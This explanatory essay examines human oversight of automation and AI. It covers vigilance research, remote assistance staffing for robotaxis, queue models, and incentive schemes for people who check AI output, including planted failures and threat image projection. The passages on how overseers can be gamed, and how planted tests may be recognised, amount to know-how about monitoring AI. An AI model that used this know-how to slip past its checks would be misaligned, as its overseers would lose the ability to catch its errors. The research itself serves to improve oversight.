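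Making the main task require more frequent responses is safer. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* (Ficarella, Maille and colleagues, 2026), 12 volunteers supervised a simplified autopilot for about 90 minutes. Every 8 to 92 seconds, the autopilot changed the aircraft's speed, heading, altitude or flaps, and the volunteers judged whether the change followed a rule. They responded more slowly after longer gaps, by roughly a quarter of a second between the shortest and the longest, but about 90% of their judgements were correct whatever the gap.

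A quarter of a second matters little in most jobs, although the true effect could be larger. The researchers left out changes that got no response, about a tenth of the total, and an employer would care most about those. Gaps between events in real work are also far longer. McWilliams and Ward (2021), in *Underload on the Road*, cite an analysis of one partly automated car whose driver had to act only once every 150 to 250 miles, or about every two and a half to four hours at 60 miles an hour.

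Some companies might prefer to turn the work into a game. *The Origins of Passive, Active, and Sleep-Related Fatigue* (Chong and Baldwin, 2021) describes a system that rewarded drivers for steering steadily and avoiding hazards. The drivers took longer to feel tired, drifted out of their lane less and were less prone to accidents. But they were steering the car themselves. A game for someone who only supervises would have to reward checking, and a supervisor of a reliable machine does very little that a game could score.

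### A second person

A second operator in Tempe might have seen the pedestrian, though this is far from certain because their job involved looking at a laptop. They would almost certainly have noticed that the driver spent a third of the journey looking at a phone. When the main danger is that someone stops watching, noticing a colleague's inattention may be more useful than providing a second pair of eyes on the road, and it doesn't require the second person to be a better observer than the first.

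No measurement supports the NTSB's judgement that two operators in a car are safer than one. The judgement rests on the general principle that two layers of protection are better than one, and the NTSB did not compare crashes or missed hazards in cars with one operator and cars with two. Two people can also relax together, or each can assume that the other is checking, which worried the group that tried out an oversight framework on a hiring system. An employer who pays for a second person should give them a separate duty to watch the first and the authority to stop the car, and should test whether pairs catch more than individuals do.

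### Devices that watch the overseer

Uber's new cameras sounded a chime when the driver looked away from the road for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor, who examined the video. A device like this has a fairly easy task because gaze direction is visible, and it would surely have reacted to a 26.5-second look away from the road.

A chime that sounded when the driver looked down might have come too late. The driver's last look down began six seconds before impact. A chime three seconds into it would have left about one second to look up, understand the scene and start braking in time to stop, and a chime after four seconds would have left no time. Reports to a supervisor are more promising. The driver's longest look came more than 23 minutes before the crash, so a supervisor who saw a report of it at once could have ended the drive. Drivers who know that someone will see such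 reports may also keep their phones in their bags. Uber told investigators that it used the cameras for coaching, but the NTSB's report gives no figures on whether drivers looked away less or noticed more hazards.

It is harder to detect people who are looking in the right direction but have stopped paying attention. Researchers tried to do this with eye tracking in the 2026 autopilot experiment. After a long gap, people moved their eyes less often and looked at one place for longer. As the session went on, they blinked more often and for longer. These patterns distinguish someone whose attention has drifted from someone who is getting drowsy, and the two may need different remedies.

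Eye movements predicted performance only slightly better than guessing. Ficarella and colleagues trained a program on each volunteer's eye movements to predict whether the next response would be fast or slow. At best, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even after the researchers excluded responses close to the volunteer's median speed. A chime that relied on it would be wrong nearly as often as right, and people soon learn to ignore such alarms. The researchers call for tests in cockpit simulators with larger groups, including pilots.

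Brain recordings have given better figures. In *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, Sebastiani, Di Flumeri and colleagues (2020) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of professional air traffic controllers during realistic 45-minute simulations, one of them almost fully automated. Their method classified changes in the controllers' vigilance with up to 84% accuracy, and was only slightly less accurate with two electrodes. That figure measures how well the method classified vigilance, not how many missed conflicts between aircraft it could predict. The study tested ten controllers, and controllers might not want to wear electrodes on every shift.

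Neither experiment tested whether a warning helps. Testing that would require giving the device to one group of overseers but not another, and counting how many failures each group catches under realistic conditions. Such conditions are uncommon in this field. Of the 20 papers on drivers of partly automated cars that McWilliams and Ward list, only two involved real roads, and no drive lasted more than an hour. For now, a camera that detects when people are looking at their phones is worth having, but a device meant to detect a wandering mind is not ready to replace any other safeguard.

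### Sleep and night shifts

Breaks, games and chimes are meant for overseers who have slept. Chong and Baldwin distinguish between the fatigue of having too little to do, the fatigue of having too much to do, and the effects of lost sleep. The distinction matters to employers because a more interesting task may help a bored overseer, but one who has been awake for 20 hours needs sleep.

Before the crash, Uber's only guidance on fatigue was a February 2018 memo reminding supervisors that tired operators should go home if necessary, without being disciplined. Operators had to take a break after at most four and a half hours of driving. Uber later adopted a proper fatigue policy and trained its operators in it, along with the four-hour limit. These precautions are reasonable, but they would not have prevented a crash in which the driver was rested, and the NTSB's report does not measure their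 effect on detection.

The airport studies don't show how long a night watch should be either. The 2023 study analysed sessions between 4 a.m. and 8 p.m., and Latscha and colleagues left out images from 10 p.m. to 3 a.m. because so few passengers came through. Their findings on session length therefore apply mostly to daytime work, when people are more alert. An organisation that monitors machines around the clock should not use these findings to justify longer night watches. It would need to compare hit rates at different hours among its own staff, and until then it has good reason to keep night watches short.

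## How many systems can one person watch?

A rested and alert overseer can still be too busy with one machine to help another. How often this happens depends on how many machines share an overseer, how often each one needs attention, and for how long.

Suppose a company runs 100 driverless cars, and each needs help once every ten hours, for an average of two minutes. The fleet sends ten requests an hour, which take 20 minutes to handle, or a third of one person's time. Because requests arrive at random, some will still arrive while a single responder is dealing with an earlier one.

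Telephone engineers use the Erlang C formula to work out how many callers will have to wait. Let a be the load, measured in people working non-stop (here 1/3), and n the number of responders on duty:

B = (aⁿ / n!) × n / (n − a)

share that wait = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aⁿ⁻¹/(n − 1)! + B)

With two responders, B is 1/15, so the share that wait is (1/15) / (1 + 1/3 + 1/15), or 4.8%. For one to three responders, the results are:

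| Responders on duty | Requests that wait | Requests that wait over 30 seconds | Time each responder is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 28% | 33% |
| 2 | 4.8% | 3.1% | 17% |
| 3 | 0.5% | 0.3% | 11% |

A second responder makes a big difference, but three responders would each have nothing to do for 89% of the shift. Responders are also expensive. Keeping one seat filled around the clock takes at least 4.2 employees working 40 hours a week, so two seats require nine people, not counting cover for holidays.

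The share of requests that have to wait also rises faster than the load. With two responders, it would go from 4.8% to 17% if each request took four minutes instead of two.

A large fleet needs far fewer responders per car than a small one if all its cars share one pool of responders. With 3,000 of these cars, requests would keep an average of ten people busy. If the company split the fleet into 30 groups of 100 cars, with two responders each, it would need 60 people on duty, and 4.8% of requests would wait. With one shared pool, it would need only 17 people, and 3.1% of requests would wait. Those 17 would also be busy 59% of the time, which may be better for their attention.

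But the 17 have much less spare capacity. If requests rose by more than 70%, they would fall steadily behind, while the 60 could handle a sixfold rise spread evenly over the fleet. The formula assumes that one car's request doesn't make another's more likely, and a small pool is safe only while that is true.

### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes they also ask remote staff to confirm it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came in at once that they created a backlog.

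These requests were correlated. Every car ran similar software, so a situation that made one car ask for help was likely to make others ask too. A car that got through one dark junction could also reach another dark one a few blocks later.

Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission in a filing that some signals were out by noon, but its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

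Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and counted as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and someone had to retrieve it after the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA (2026), reported that more than 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but they seem to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

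SFCTA reported that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. According to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes.

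A few extra staff would not have solved this, as the imaginary fleet of 100 cars shows. Three responders normally answer 99.5% of the fleet's requests without delay. If all 100 cars ask for help at once and each request takes two minutes, the last car waits 66 minutes before anyone looks at it. The company would need 50 responders to start on every request within two minutes, and they would have almost nothing to do on any other day.

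Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". This seems right, since traffic lights had been failing for about five hours before the surge, and Waymo took almost another hour to suspend the service. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, according to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS). Staff who deal with each car separately may struggle to clear such a jam, because they have to move the cars in the right order.

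Waymo has since set up an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, which should help managers react sooner. It can also mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. The drawback is that cars then cross more junctions without the human check that Waymo introduced as a precaution. The 7,000 crossings suggest that the software can usually cope, but Waymo hasn't published how often the remote staff told a car not to go.

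Companies can also match the size of the fleet to the staff available. Zoox, a robotaxi company, told the US Senate that it tracks in real time how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, brings in more staff, transfers work to another centre or makes fewer cars available. This is cheaper than paying 50 people to wait for an emergency, but it only works if the company acts early, because cars already on the road still need somewhere to go. A car that stops in a junction because it can't get an answer adds to the congestion delaying the others.

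### How robotaxi companies staff remote assistance

Zoox's account comes from the letters that Aurora (2026) and six other companies sent to Senator Markey. According to Waymo's letter, about half of its remote staff are in Arizona and Michigan and the other half are in the Philippines. The staff who handle collisions and deal with the police are all in the United States.

Waymo has one person on duty for every 43 cars, but that ratio is not evidence that 43 is a safe number. To judge whether it is safe, an outsider would need to know how often the cars ask for help and how long each request takes. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff help.

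Waymo's other figures do set an upper limit on staff time per trip. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 paid trips a week. The staff can therefore spend an average of no more than about 106 seconds on each trip, even if they never pause. The true figure is probably much lower, because Waymo's letter describes interactions that last seconds and, according to Waymo, the car resolves most of its questions before anyone replies.

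Better software should reduce the number of requests, but might not reduce the work as much. Motional, another of the seven, reported that about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 involved unusual stationary obstacles. By 2026 that share had fallen to 6%, because the cars had become better at driving around such obstacles. The requests that remain may be stranger and take longer to answer. If so, a company that cuts staff in proportion to requests will cut too many.

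The companies also differ in what they let remote staff do and how long they work:

| Company | Most that remote staff can do | Typical working pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Give advice; move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph, which they have only done in training | Nine-hour shifts, with breaks when tired |
| Tesla | Drive the car at up to 10 mph as a last resort | 7.5 hours of active work, plus two 15-minute breaks and lunch |
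| Aurora (trucks) | Give advice | 12-hour day or night shifts |
| May Mobility | Suggest a manoeuvre or approve one that the car proposes | Shifts of 7 hours 45 minutes, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |

None of the letters contains evidence that its schedule keeps people alert. Such evidence matters most for Aurora's 12-hour night shifts. Aurora does train its staff to manage fatigue and lets them report it without punishment.

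How many cars one person can handle depends largely on whether they advise the cars or drive them. An adviser can answer one car after another because each car keeps control of its own steering and brakes. A remote driver has to give one car their full attention and react to events as they happen. Connection delays also matter more for a remote driver. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Tesla's speed limit makes sense because a car travels about 4 feet in that time at 10 mph and 20 feet at 45 mph.

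A remote worker's advice can still lead to a dangerous manoeuvre. The NTSB found that a Waymo car passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information, although all seven companies told the Senate that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice. The software is a useful check on the human, but it may be least reliable in the situations where it needs human help. Assigning more cars to each person also puts pressure on them to answer quickly. Waymo measures both correctness and handling time, which is sensible only if correctness comes first.

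No federal standard covers remote assistance. California has more rules, and its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted new ones on April 28, 2026. According to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), it can now restrict a company's fleet size, as well as where, how fast and in what weather the company's vehicles drive. The state could therefore make a company with too few remote staff run fewer cars.

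The rules also require companies to report more about problems, including system failures and stuck vehicles, though the details depend on the permit type. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that, from July 1, 2026, police who see a driverless vehicle apparently break a traffic law can issue a notice, and the company has 72 hours to respond.

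A separate state law, AB 1777, gave companies until the same date to provide a phone line on which first responders can reach a person within 30 seconds. In the table above, a staff of three answers 99.7% of requests within 30 seconds, but the formula applies to an ordinary day. At a hearing in March, Waymo said it had improved its staffing for major incidents but couldn't give the number of extra staff. A regulator could test the line by simulating a surge in calls and timing the answers.

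### Noticing trouble on many screens

Robotaxi staff respond when a car sends a help request, but someone who monitors machines continuously has to notice problems without being alerted. The more machines that person monitors, the less attention each one gets, even when nothing is wrong.

Hospitals have tested this with people who watch patients' heart rhythms on screens, often from another part of the building. Segall and colleagues' *Patient load effects on response time to critical arrhythmias in cardiac telemetry* (2015) randomly assigned 42 technicians and nurses from cardiac units to watch 16, 24, 32, 40 or 48 patients each for four hours. Most of the signals were recordings from real patients, but one simulated patient went into ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping blood. Participants also had to document events and report them by phone, as they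 would at work.

The more patients people watched, the longer they took to report the emergency. People with 48 patients missed the goal of responding in less than 20 seconds significantly more often than people with any other number of patients. They also had more to write down and more calls to make, so interruptions, as well as the number of screens, probably slowed their responses.

A watcher who looks at each patient in turn for one second returns to the same patient every 16 seconds with 16 patients and every 48 seconds with 48. An emergency that starts at a random moment then goes unseen for an average of 8 seconds in the first case and 24 in the second. Real watchers don't scan this evenly. An alarm or a glimpse of an odd trace can draw their attention sooner, but a phone call can stop the scan altogether.

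Responses in the trial slowed as the load rose, not only above 40 patients. The trial also had only about eight people at each load and tested no load between 40 and 48, so it can't establish 40 as a cutoff. However, AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, cites a study, apparently this one, as showing that responsibility for more than 40 patients significantly delays the detection of serious arrhythmias. A hospital that allows 40 patients per watcher is accepting slower responses than it would get with 16, and it has to weigh that delay against the cost of hiring more watchers.

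Real watchers may also be slower than the participants, who knew they were in an experiment and faced an emergency within four hours. Segall, Joines and Baldwin (2022) later used simulated arrhythmias to test monitoring in hospitals. Nurses responded more slowly when they felt busier, and experience made no difference. The researchers couldn't fully separate workload from other influences, but the result suggests that counting patients isn't enough to gauge workload, because 30 stable patients may be less work than 15 who keep setting off alarms. The result also gives managers little reason to assign experienced watchers more patients.

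### Minimum crews

Airliners and nuclear reactors have minimum crew sizes that don't depend on the average workload. One person could easily do everything during most of a flight or a night shift. The rest of the crew is there for the few minutes when several things need doing at once, and in case someone falls ill.

Aircraft makers and airlines have been interested in using fewer pilots as automation improves. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore commissioned research on two proposals. What EASA calls "extended minimum-crew operations" would leave one pilot at the controls during the cruise, the long middle part of a flight. "Single-pilot operations" would have only one pilot for the whole flight.

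*Final report on risk assessments for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) concluded that, with today's cockpits, nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that one pilot is as safe as two. According to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research* (2025), EASA wants more research and new technology before it recommends letting one pilot fly large aircraft that now need two.

This means that the people who want a smaller crew have not met the burden of proof, but it doesn't prove that flying with one pilot is more dangerous. IFALPA, the international federation of pilots' associations, goes further and argues that automation cannot make up for the missing pilot without compromising safety. Pilots have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the risks they list are real: a single pilot may be overloaded, exhausted or incapacitated, or may make an error that nobody else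 is there to catch. How many errors a second person would catch depends partly on whether they check independently.

The burden of proof matters because evidence about rare failures is hard to collect. A regulator that allows a smaller crew until someone shows that it is dangerous may wait years for an accident. A regulator that requires proof of safety first may keep requiring a second person who isn't needed. On an airliner carrying hundreds of people, an unneeded crew member is a much more acceptable mistake than a crew that is too small. Uber faced no comparable requirement to prove safety when it removed the second person from its test cars.

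American reactors have traditionally had fixed crews too. Section 50.54(m) of the federal nuclear regulations requires at least two senior operators and two operators on site for each shift at a plant with one reactor running. A senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and another licensed person must be at the controls. A plant with two running reactors needs more people, but not always twice as many, because some staff can cover both.

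Companies that build new types of reactor can now choose a different set of rules, Part 53, which took effect on April 29, 2026 (NRC, 2026). The NRC's list of effective dates shows a further change from May 15. PolicyRisk's summary of the rule, *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors*, reports that it allows smaller crews and remote operation. The rule also creates a category for reactors that can deal with accidents without relying on their operators, and lets operators work under a general licence instead of individual ones.

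Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* explains that Part 53 gives companies flexibility in staffing in return for a more rigorous safety case, which they must keep up to date for as long as the plant runs. A small crew is easier to justify if the reactor shuts itself down and stays cool for days without help, because the operators then have time to diagnose the problem and call in colleagues.

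The same reasoning applies to remote assistance, where one person can look after many cars if each car can wait safely for an answer. The companies generally treat stopping or pulling over as safe. During the power cut, stopping protected the passengers but blocked an ambulance. Before assigning more machines to each person, an employer should find out how long a machine can wait without causing harm, including to people outside it, and what happens when hundreds are waiting at once.

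## Do pay and blame make people check more carefully?

Even a fully staffed oversight team may do little checking if its members gain nothing from it. When an AI system is right 99% of the time, even perfect checking changes only one result in a hundred. An overseer who approves everything will therefore look almost as good as one who reads every line, and an employer who pays for accurate results is paying mostly for the machine's accuracy.

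Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the "human-AI contracting paradox" in 2025. According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed for consistent checking rises sharply as errors become rarer. This can happen even when a person and an AI system together would get the best results. A sensible firm might then delay adopting the better system, run it unchecked and accept some failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

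### Why the price rises

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, turn the argument into a model. The machine makes an error with probability p. The overseer chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, which has a personal cost c(e), and catches and corrects an error with probability q(e). The final result is wrong only if the machine errs and the overseer misses it:

accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

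The employer can't observe the overseer's effort, and pay can't be negative. The overseer chooses the effort that maximizes expected pay minus the cost of effort.

In the simplest case, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, and the overseer values every dollar equally. If the employer pays R dollars for each correct result, the overseer expects to gain:

R(1 − p + pe) − e²/2

If an overseer earns R for each correct item and the machine has an error rate of p, a little more effort raises expected pay at the rate Rp. It also raises the cost of effort at the rate e, where e is the current level of effort, so the overseer stops adding effort when e = Rp. With an error rate of 0.01, the employer must pay $50 per correct item to get an effort of 0.5, which catches half of the errors.

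This is a very bad deal for the employer, who pays an average of $49.75 an item for effort that costs the overseer the equivalent of 12.5 cents. An overseer who did nothing would still collect $49.50. If the machine improved to one error in 10,000 items, the reward would have to be $5,000.

Yin and colleagues prove that the same thing happens whenever pay rises linearly with the number of correct results. Expected pay must then be at least C/p, where C depends on how much effort the employer wants. Spot checks don't lower this minimum, because an employer who verifies one item in ten has to offer ten times the reward on that item.

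A second theorem covers every payment rule based only on accuracy, including bonuses for a high overall score and comparisons with colleagues' answers. For an overseer who values every dollar equally, expected pay must grow at least in proportion to log(1/p) as the error rate p falls. This minimum still rises without limit, but much more slowly than 1/p. When errors fall from one in 100 to one in 10,000, log(1/p) doubles, while 1/p rises a hundredfold.

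The proof of the second theorem requires a single payment rule to work at every error rate, so an employer who rewrites the contract as the machine improves can avoid its conclusion. Suppose the employer in the example pays $82 for each batch of 100 results without an error, and nothing otherwise. The overseer would again choose an effort of 0.5 and would earn the bonus about 61% of the time, at an average cost of 50 cents an item. At one error in 10,000, the batch would have to contain 10,000 items and the bonus would be about $8,200, but the average cost would still be 50 cents an item.

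This has the same weaknesses as an annual bonus for a year without accidents. Somebody has to find out whether 10,000 results contain an error. An overseer who knows that one has already slipped through has no reason to check the rest of the batch and is better off not reporting the error.

Paying for checking is also much cheaper if people can tell where the machine is likely to fail, one of the remedies Wharton recommends. If all the errors fell within a recognisable tenth of the items, the error rate there would be 10%, and a $5 reward on those items alone would be enough. The average cost over all items would drop from $49.75 to about 48 cents. Cachon also favours making inspection quicker and easier, according to Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*. In the example, halving the cost of effort would halve the reward needed, but the reward would still rise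 as errors became rarer.

Some employers may stop paying for careful work. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) models a worker who can do a job carefully or carelessly. To make care worthwhile, pay for a good result must be at least the extra effort of careful work, valued in money, divided by the chance that careless work fails. Fahn, Li and Sun assume that AI reduces the effort of careless work more than that of careful work, so the extra effort grows. Firms may then switch to low-paid jobs that demand little effort, even where careful work would create more value, and both firms and workers can end up worse off. This result is theoretical, but employers could plausibly keep oversight jobs while no longer paying enough to get careful checking.

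### Paying for planted failures

Yin and colleagues propose a way to pay for checking that does not depend on how often the machine fails. The employer deliberately makes the machine's output wrong in a small share of items, ρ, and pays the overseer a bonus, b, for each of these planted failures they correct. In the simple example, the overseer now chooses e = ρb.

If failures are planted in 2% of items and the overseer earns a $25 bonus for each one caught, the overseer again chooses an effort of 0.5. The expected bonus is 0.02 × 25 × 0.5, or 25 cents an item, however good the machine becomes. This excludes base pay and the cost of creating the planted failures. To catch 90% of errors, the bonus would have to be $45, which would raise the expected bonus to 81 cents an item.

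The scheme depends on strong assumptions. The overseer must know the share of planted failures and the size of the bonus, and respond rationally to both. Planted failures must also look real. If an overseer thinks an ordinary item has only a 1.6% chance of being planted, rather than 2%, effort on that item falls from 0.5 to 0.4. An overseer who can always recognise planted failures will collect every bonus and ignore all other items.

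The model also has no false alarms, since its overseers never turn a correct result into a wrong one. That is reasonable for the data labelling Yin and colleagues have in mind, where workers must supply the right answer to earn the bonus. It does not suit an approver who only says yes or no, because without a charge for objecting, the approver can earn every bonus by objecting to everything. In the example, a charge of about 51 cents for each false alarm would cancel this incentive, and the approver would object whenever the evidence fits a failure better than a normal case.

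Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on real survey and protein data, but with simulated workers whose behavior followed the model. The scheme still beat the alternatives when simulated workers cared less about money than the employer had assumed. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people respond the same way.

### What money does in experiments

People respond quickly to bonuses, though often in the wrong way. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes an experiment in which 180 people had five minutes to classify distorted pictures with advice from an AI system. One group earned six pence for each correct answer. A second group earned three pence for each correct answer, plus a flat bonus of three pence each time they classified a picture themselves instead of accepting the advice. The bonus cut the share of advice that people accepted outright from 50.5% to 13%.

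The bonus did not make them more accurate. They got 63% of the pictures right, compared with 64% in the first group. In 45% of cases where they chose to solve the picture themselves, they submitted the AI system's answer anyway, compared with 17% in the first group. Some agreed with the answer, but others wrote that they did this to collect the bonus. An employer who rewards visible signs of checking, such as time spent on a page or the number of objections, could get the same result.

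A third group earned a larger bonus, but only on pictures where the AI system was unsure. On pictures that people usually classify better than the AI system, this group got 57% right, compared with 50% in the first group. This is promising, but the difference is small for groups of 60 people, and the paper's significance tests seem to overstate its certainty. The AI system was also wrong often enough to make checking worthwhile, unlike a system that rarely fails.

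A bonus for accuracy had little effect in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), where paid raters checked factual sentences from Google's chatbot. Some raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80% right. On sentences where an AI fact-checker was unsure, raters working without its help got 68.9% right when offered the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. On sentences the AI fact-checker got wrong, they got 67.1% right with the bonus and 61.4% without it, a difference that was barely statistically significant. Raters who saw the AI fact-checker's verdict still relied on it too much when offered the bonus.

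Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, also found no benefit. They told some of their 192 participants they could earn a £6 bonus for questioning an AI system well, and these participants judged its answers no more accurately than the other participants did. But the bonus depended on whether the same AI system did better on other questions after imitating their way of questioning it, and nobody earned it. The study is a poor test of whether money works, because participants couldn't connect the reward to what they were doing.

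Experiments with rare targets are closer to an overseer's job, and money helped more in these experiments. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes two of them. In 2009, Navalpakkam and colleagues reduced the low-prevalence effect by rewarding people for correct answers and penalising them for missed targets. In 2023, Hadjipanayi and colleagues reduced it by attaching high rewards to the rarest targets. Both results make sense if people set their response criterion according to how much they lose from each kind of error.

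Money seems less reliable against the vigilance decrement. Esterman, Grosso and colleagues had earlier found that continuous rewards and punishments improved people's attention overall but did not stop it declining. They suspected that people lost motivation because less money remained to be won as the task went on. Their *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* (2016) reports that anticipating a reward can lessen the decline. An employer who pays bonuses might therefore do better to keep something at stake until the end of a shift than to pay out evenly.

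### Motivation without money

Kunar and colleagues tested cheaper methods. In most of their five experiments, people without medical training searched 500 mammograms for cancer, which was present in 20 of them. Each condition had 20 participants.

In the first experiment, some people got made-up feedback after each block saying that they were missing about 40% of cancers while most people missed 20%. They then missed fewer cancers than people who got no feedback and took longer before deciding that an image was clear. They also raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell cancers from clear images didn't change, so much of the gain came from a greater willingness to report cancer. Telling people they were doing better than average didn't affect their performance, although this group reported the most motivation.

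In the second experiment, participants received feedback that they were doing badly on both misses and false alarms. They then raised more false alarms and did not reliably miss fewer cancers. Criticising people for both kinds of error evidently doesn't make them better at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

Signing a pledge to do one's best reduced misses when people searched for a letter T among Ls, but not when they searched for cancers in mammograms. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people who look at mammograms already feel that the task matters. In the last experiment, however, people who read a passage about the harm caused by wrong diagnoses, ending with an appeal to help save lives, missed fewer cancers than people who read a neutral description, and did not raise noticeably more false alarms.

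That seems to contradict Mackworth, whose appeals for special attention achieved nothing. One difference is that the passage explained why the task mattered instead of only asking for effort. The passage might also work only once. Each participant read it before a single session, and an overseer who hears the same speech before 200 shifts a year may stop listening. Professionals may have less to gain from such a speech if they already know the harm a miss can cause.

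In a real workplace, overseers who discover that their employer gives them false feedback have no reason to believe later scores. True feedback would be better, but to provide it the employer needs cases where it knows the AI failed.

### Can blame do what pay cannot?

Blame costs an employer much less than pay. Suppose that instead of paying the overseer $50 for each correct result, the employer in the earlier example fined the overseer $50 for each error that got through. The overseer would choose the same effort, 0.5, and the fines would average 25 cents an item. A wage of about 38 cents an item would cover both the fines and the effort.

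Both Yin et al. and Fahn et al. rule out such a fine by assuming that pay can't fall below zero. The assumption is realistic, since the fine would have to be $5,000 if the machine made one error in 10,000 items. Dismissal, prosecution and disgrace can hurt more than any fine an employee could afford, but they don't become more severe as the machine improves. If missing an error costs the overseer the equivalent of $50, the overseer catches half of the errors when the machine makes one in 100 items. When it makes one in 10,000, an overseer facing the same penalty catches only one error in 200.

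*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model. The model adds the worker's loss from a failure to the reward for success, then multiplies the benefit of checking by the AI system's error rate. Threats and rewards therefore both give the worker less reason to check as errors become rarer. The paper also shows that changing a worker's incentives can leave the institution worse off.

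A vivid threat may worry people more than its probability justifies. *Losses Motivate Cognitive Effort More Than Gains in Effort-Based Decision Making* offers some evidence that losses motivate people more than gains do. It reports an experiment in which 30 students responded to a running counter while facing possible gains or losses. But each ten-minute run had about 80 targets, and the students saw their response time after each one, while someone watching for a failure that comes once a year gets no such reminders.

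### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator often takes the blame when an automated system fails, even if the operator had little control over what went wrong. In Elish's analogy, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

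The Tempe crash fits this description only in part. Prosecutors charged the driver and not Uber, although Uber's design relied on that one person to prevent a collision. But an attentive driver could have stopped the car in time. The term fits better when an overseer has six seconds per case or can't see the information that would reveal the error. Blame can't improve watching in such a job, because trying harder wouldn't help. It may also do harm if it lets the company avoid fixing the design.

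Punishing people for missed failures is also a poor way to remove bad overseers. If the machine fails once a year, a good overseer who catches 80% of failures has a 67% chance of missing at least one within five years, and a worse overseer who catches 60% has a 92% chance. An employer who dismissed everyone after their first miss would lose most of the good overseers within those five years, along with the bad ones.

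No experiment has settled whether punishing the final reviewer makes the next one check more carefully. The false-feedback results suggest that people who fear missing something object more often without getting better at detecting problems. The extra objections could be worthwhile where false alarms do little harm. If managers also blame overseers for delays, they may go back to approving everything, because delays happen every day.

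The effect on reporting is easier to predict. Unlike a crash, a near miss can be hidden, because the overseer is often the only person who knows about it. For example, they may have approved a bad action that happened to do no harm. If overseers are punished for reporting near misses and face no penalty for staying silent, few will report them. The Air Force's missile officers hid their weaknesses for much the same reason. The missing reports matter most to an employer whose machine rarely fails, because near misses are much of the evidence it has.

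It makes more sense to punish conduct that the overseer controls and the employer can observe on an ordinary day. A driver who watches television at the wheel is doing something wrong whether or not the car fails, so the chance of being caught doesn't fall as the car improves. But someone has to look, and Uber's supervisors rarely watched the videos of their drivers. Video is less useful for judging approvers, because they can look at a request without reading it. To find out whether approvers check, an employer needs to send them some requests that they should refuse.

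## Can planted failures test overseers and keep them alert?

Most airport screeners will never see a real bomb in a passenger's bag, so airports use threat image projection (TIP) to show them artificial threats during their normal work. These planted threats give screeners something to find and give the employer a record of hits and misses, which real threats are too rare to provide.

### How threat image projection works

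The system uses a library of prepared threat images. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes a European airport with two libraries of about 1,000 images each, mostly of bombs. Every item appears in four images, each from a different angle.

Airports that use this system typically plant an image of a threat in 1% to 4% of bags. The software puts a randomly chosen image at a random position in the picture of the bag and matches its colour and brightness to the other contents. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was planted. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the planted image, since the bag could also contain a real threat. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for traces of explosives. If the screener misses a planted image, the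 system notifies them.

The system records every hit and miss. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a threshold. According to *Aviation Security* (2016), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), an officer at the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) may need retraining after falling short of a secret target in a single month.

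The system also avoids the problem that Caruso and colleagues found in laboratory searches, where feedback after every case made people more reluctant to report a target. Screeners get feedback only after they raise an alarm or miss a planted threat.

### How many planted failures does a fair score need?

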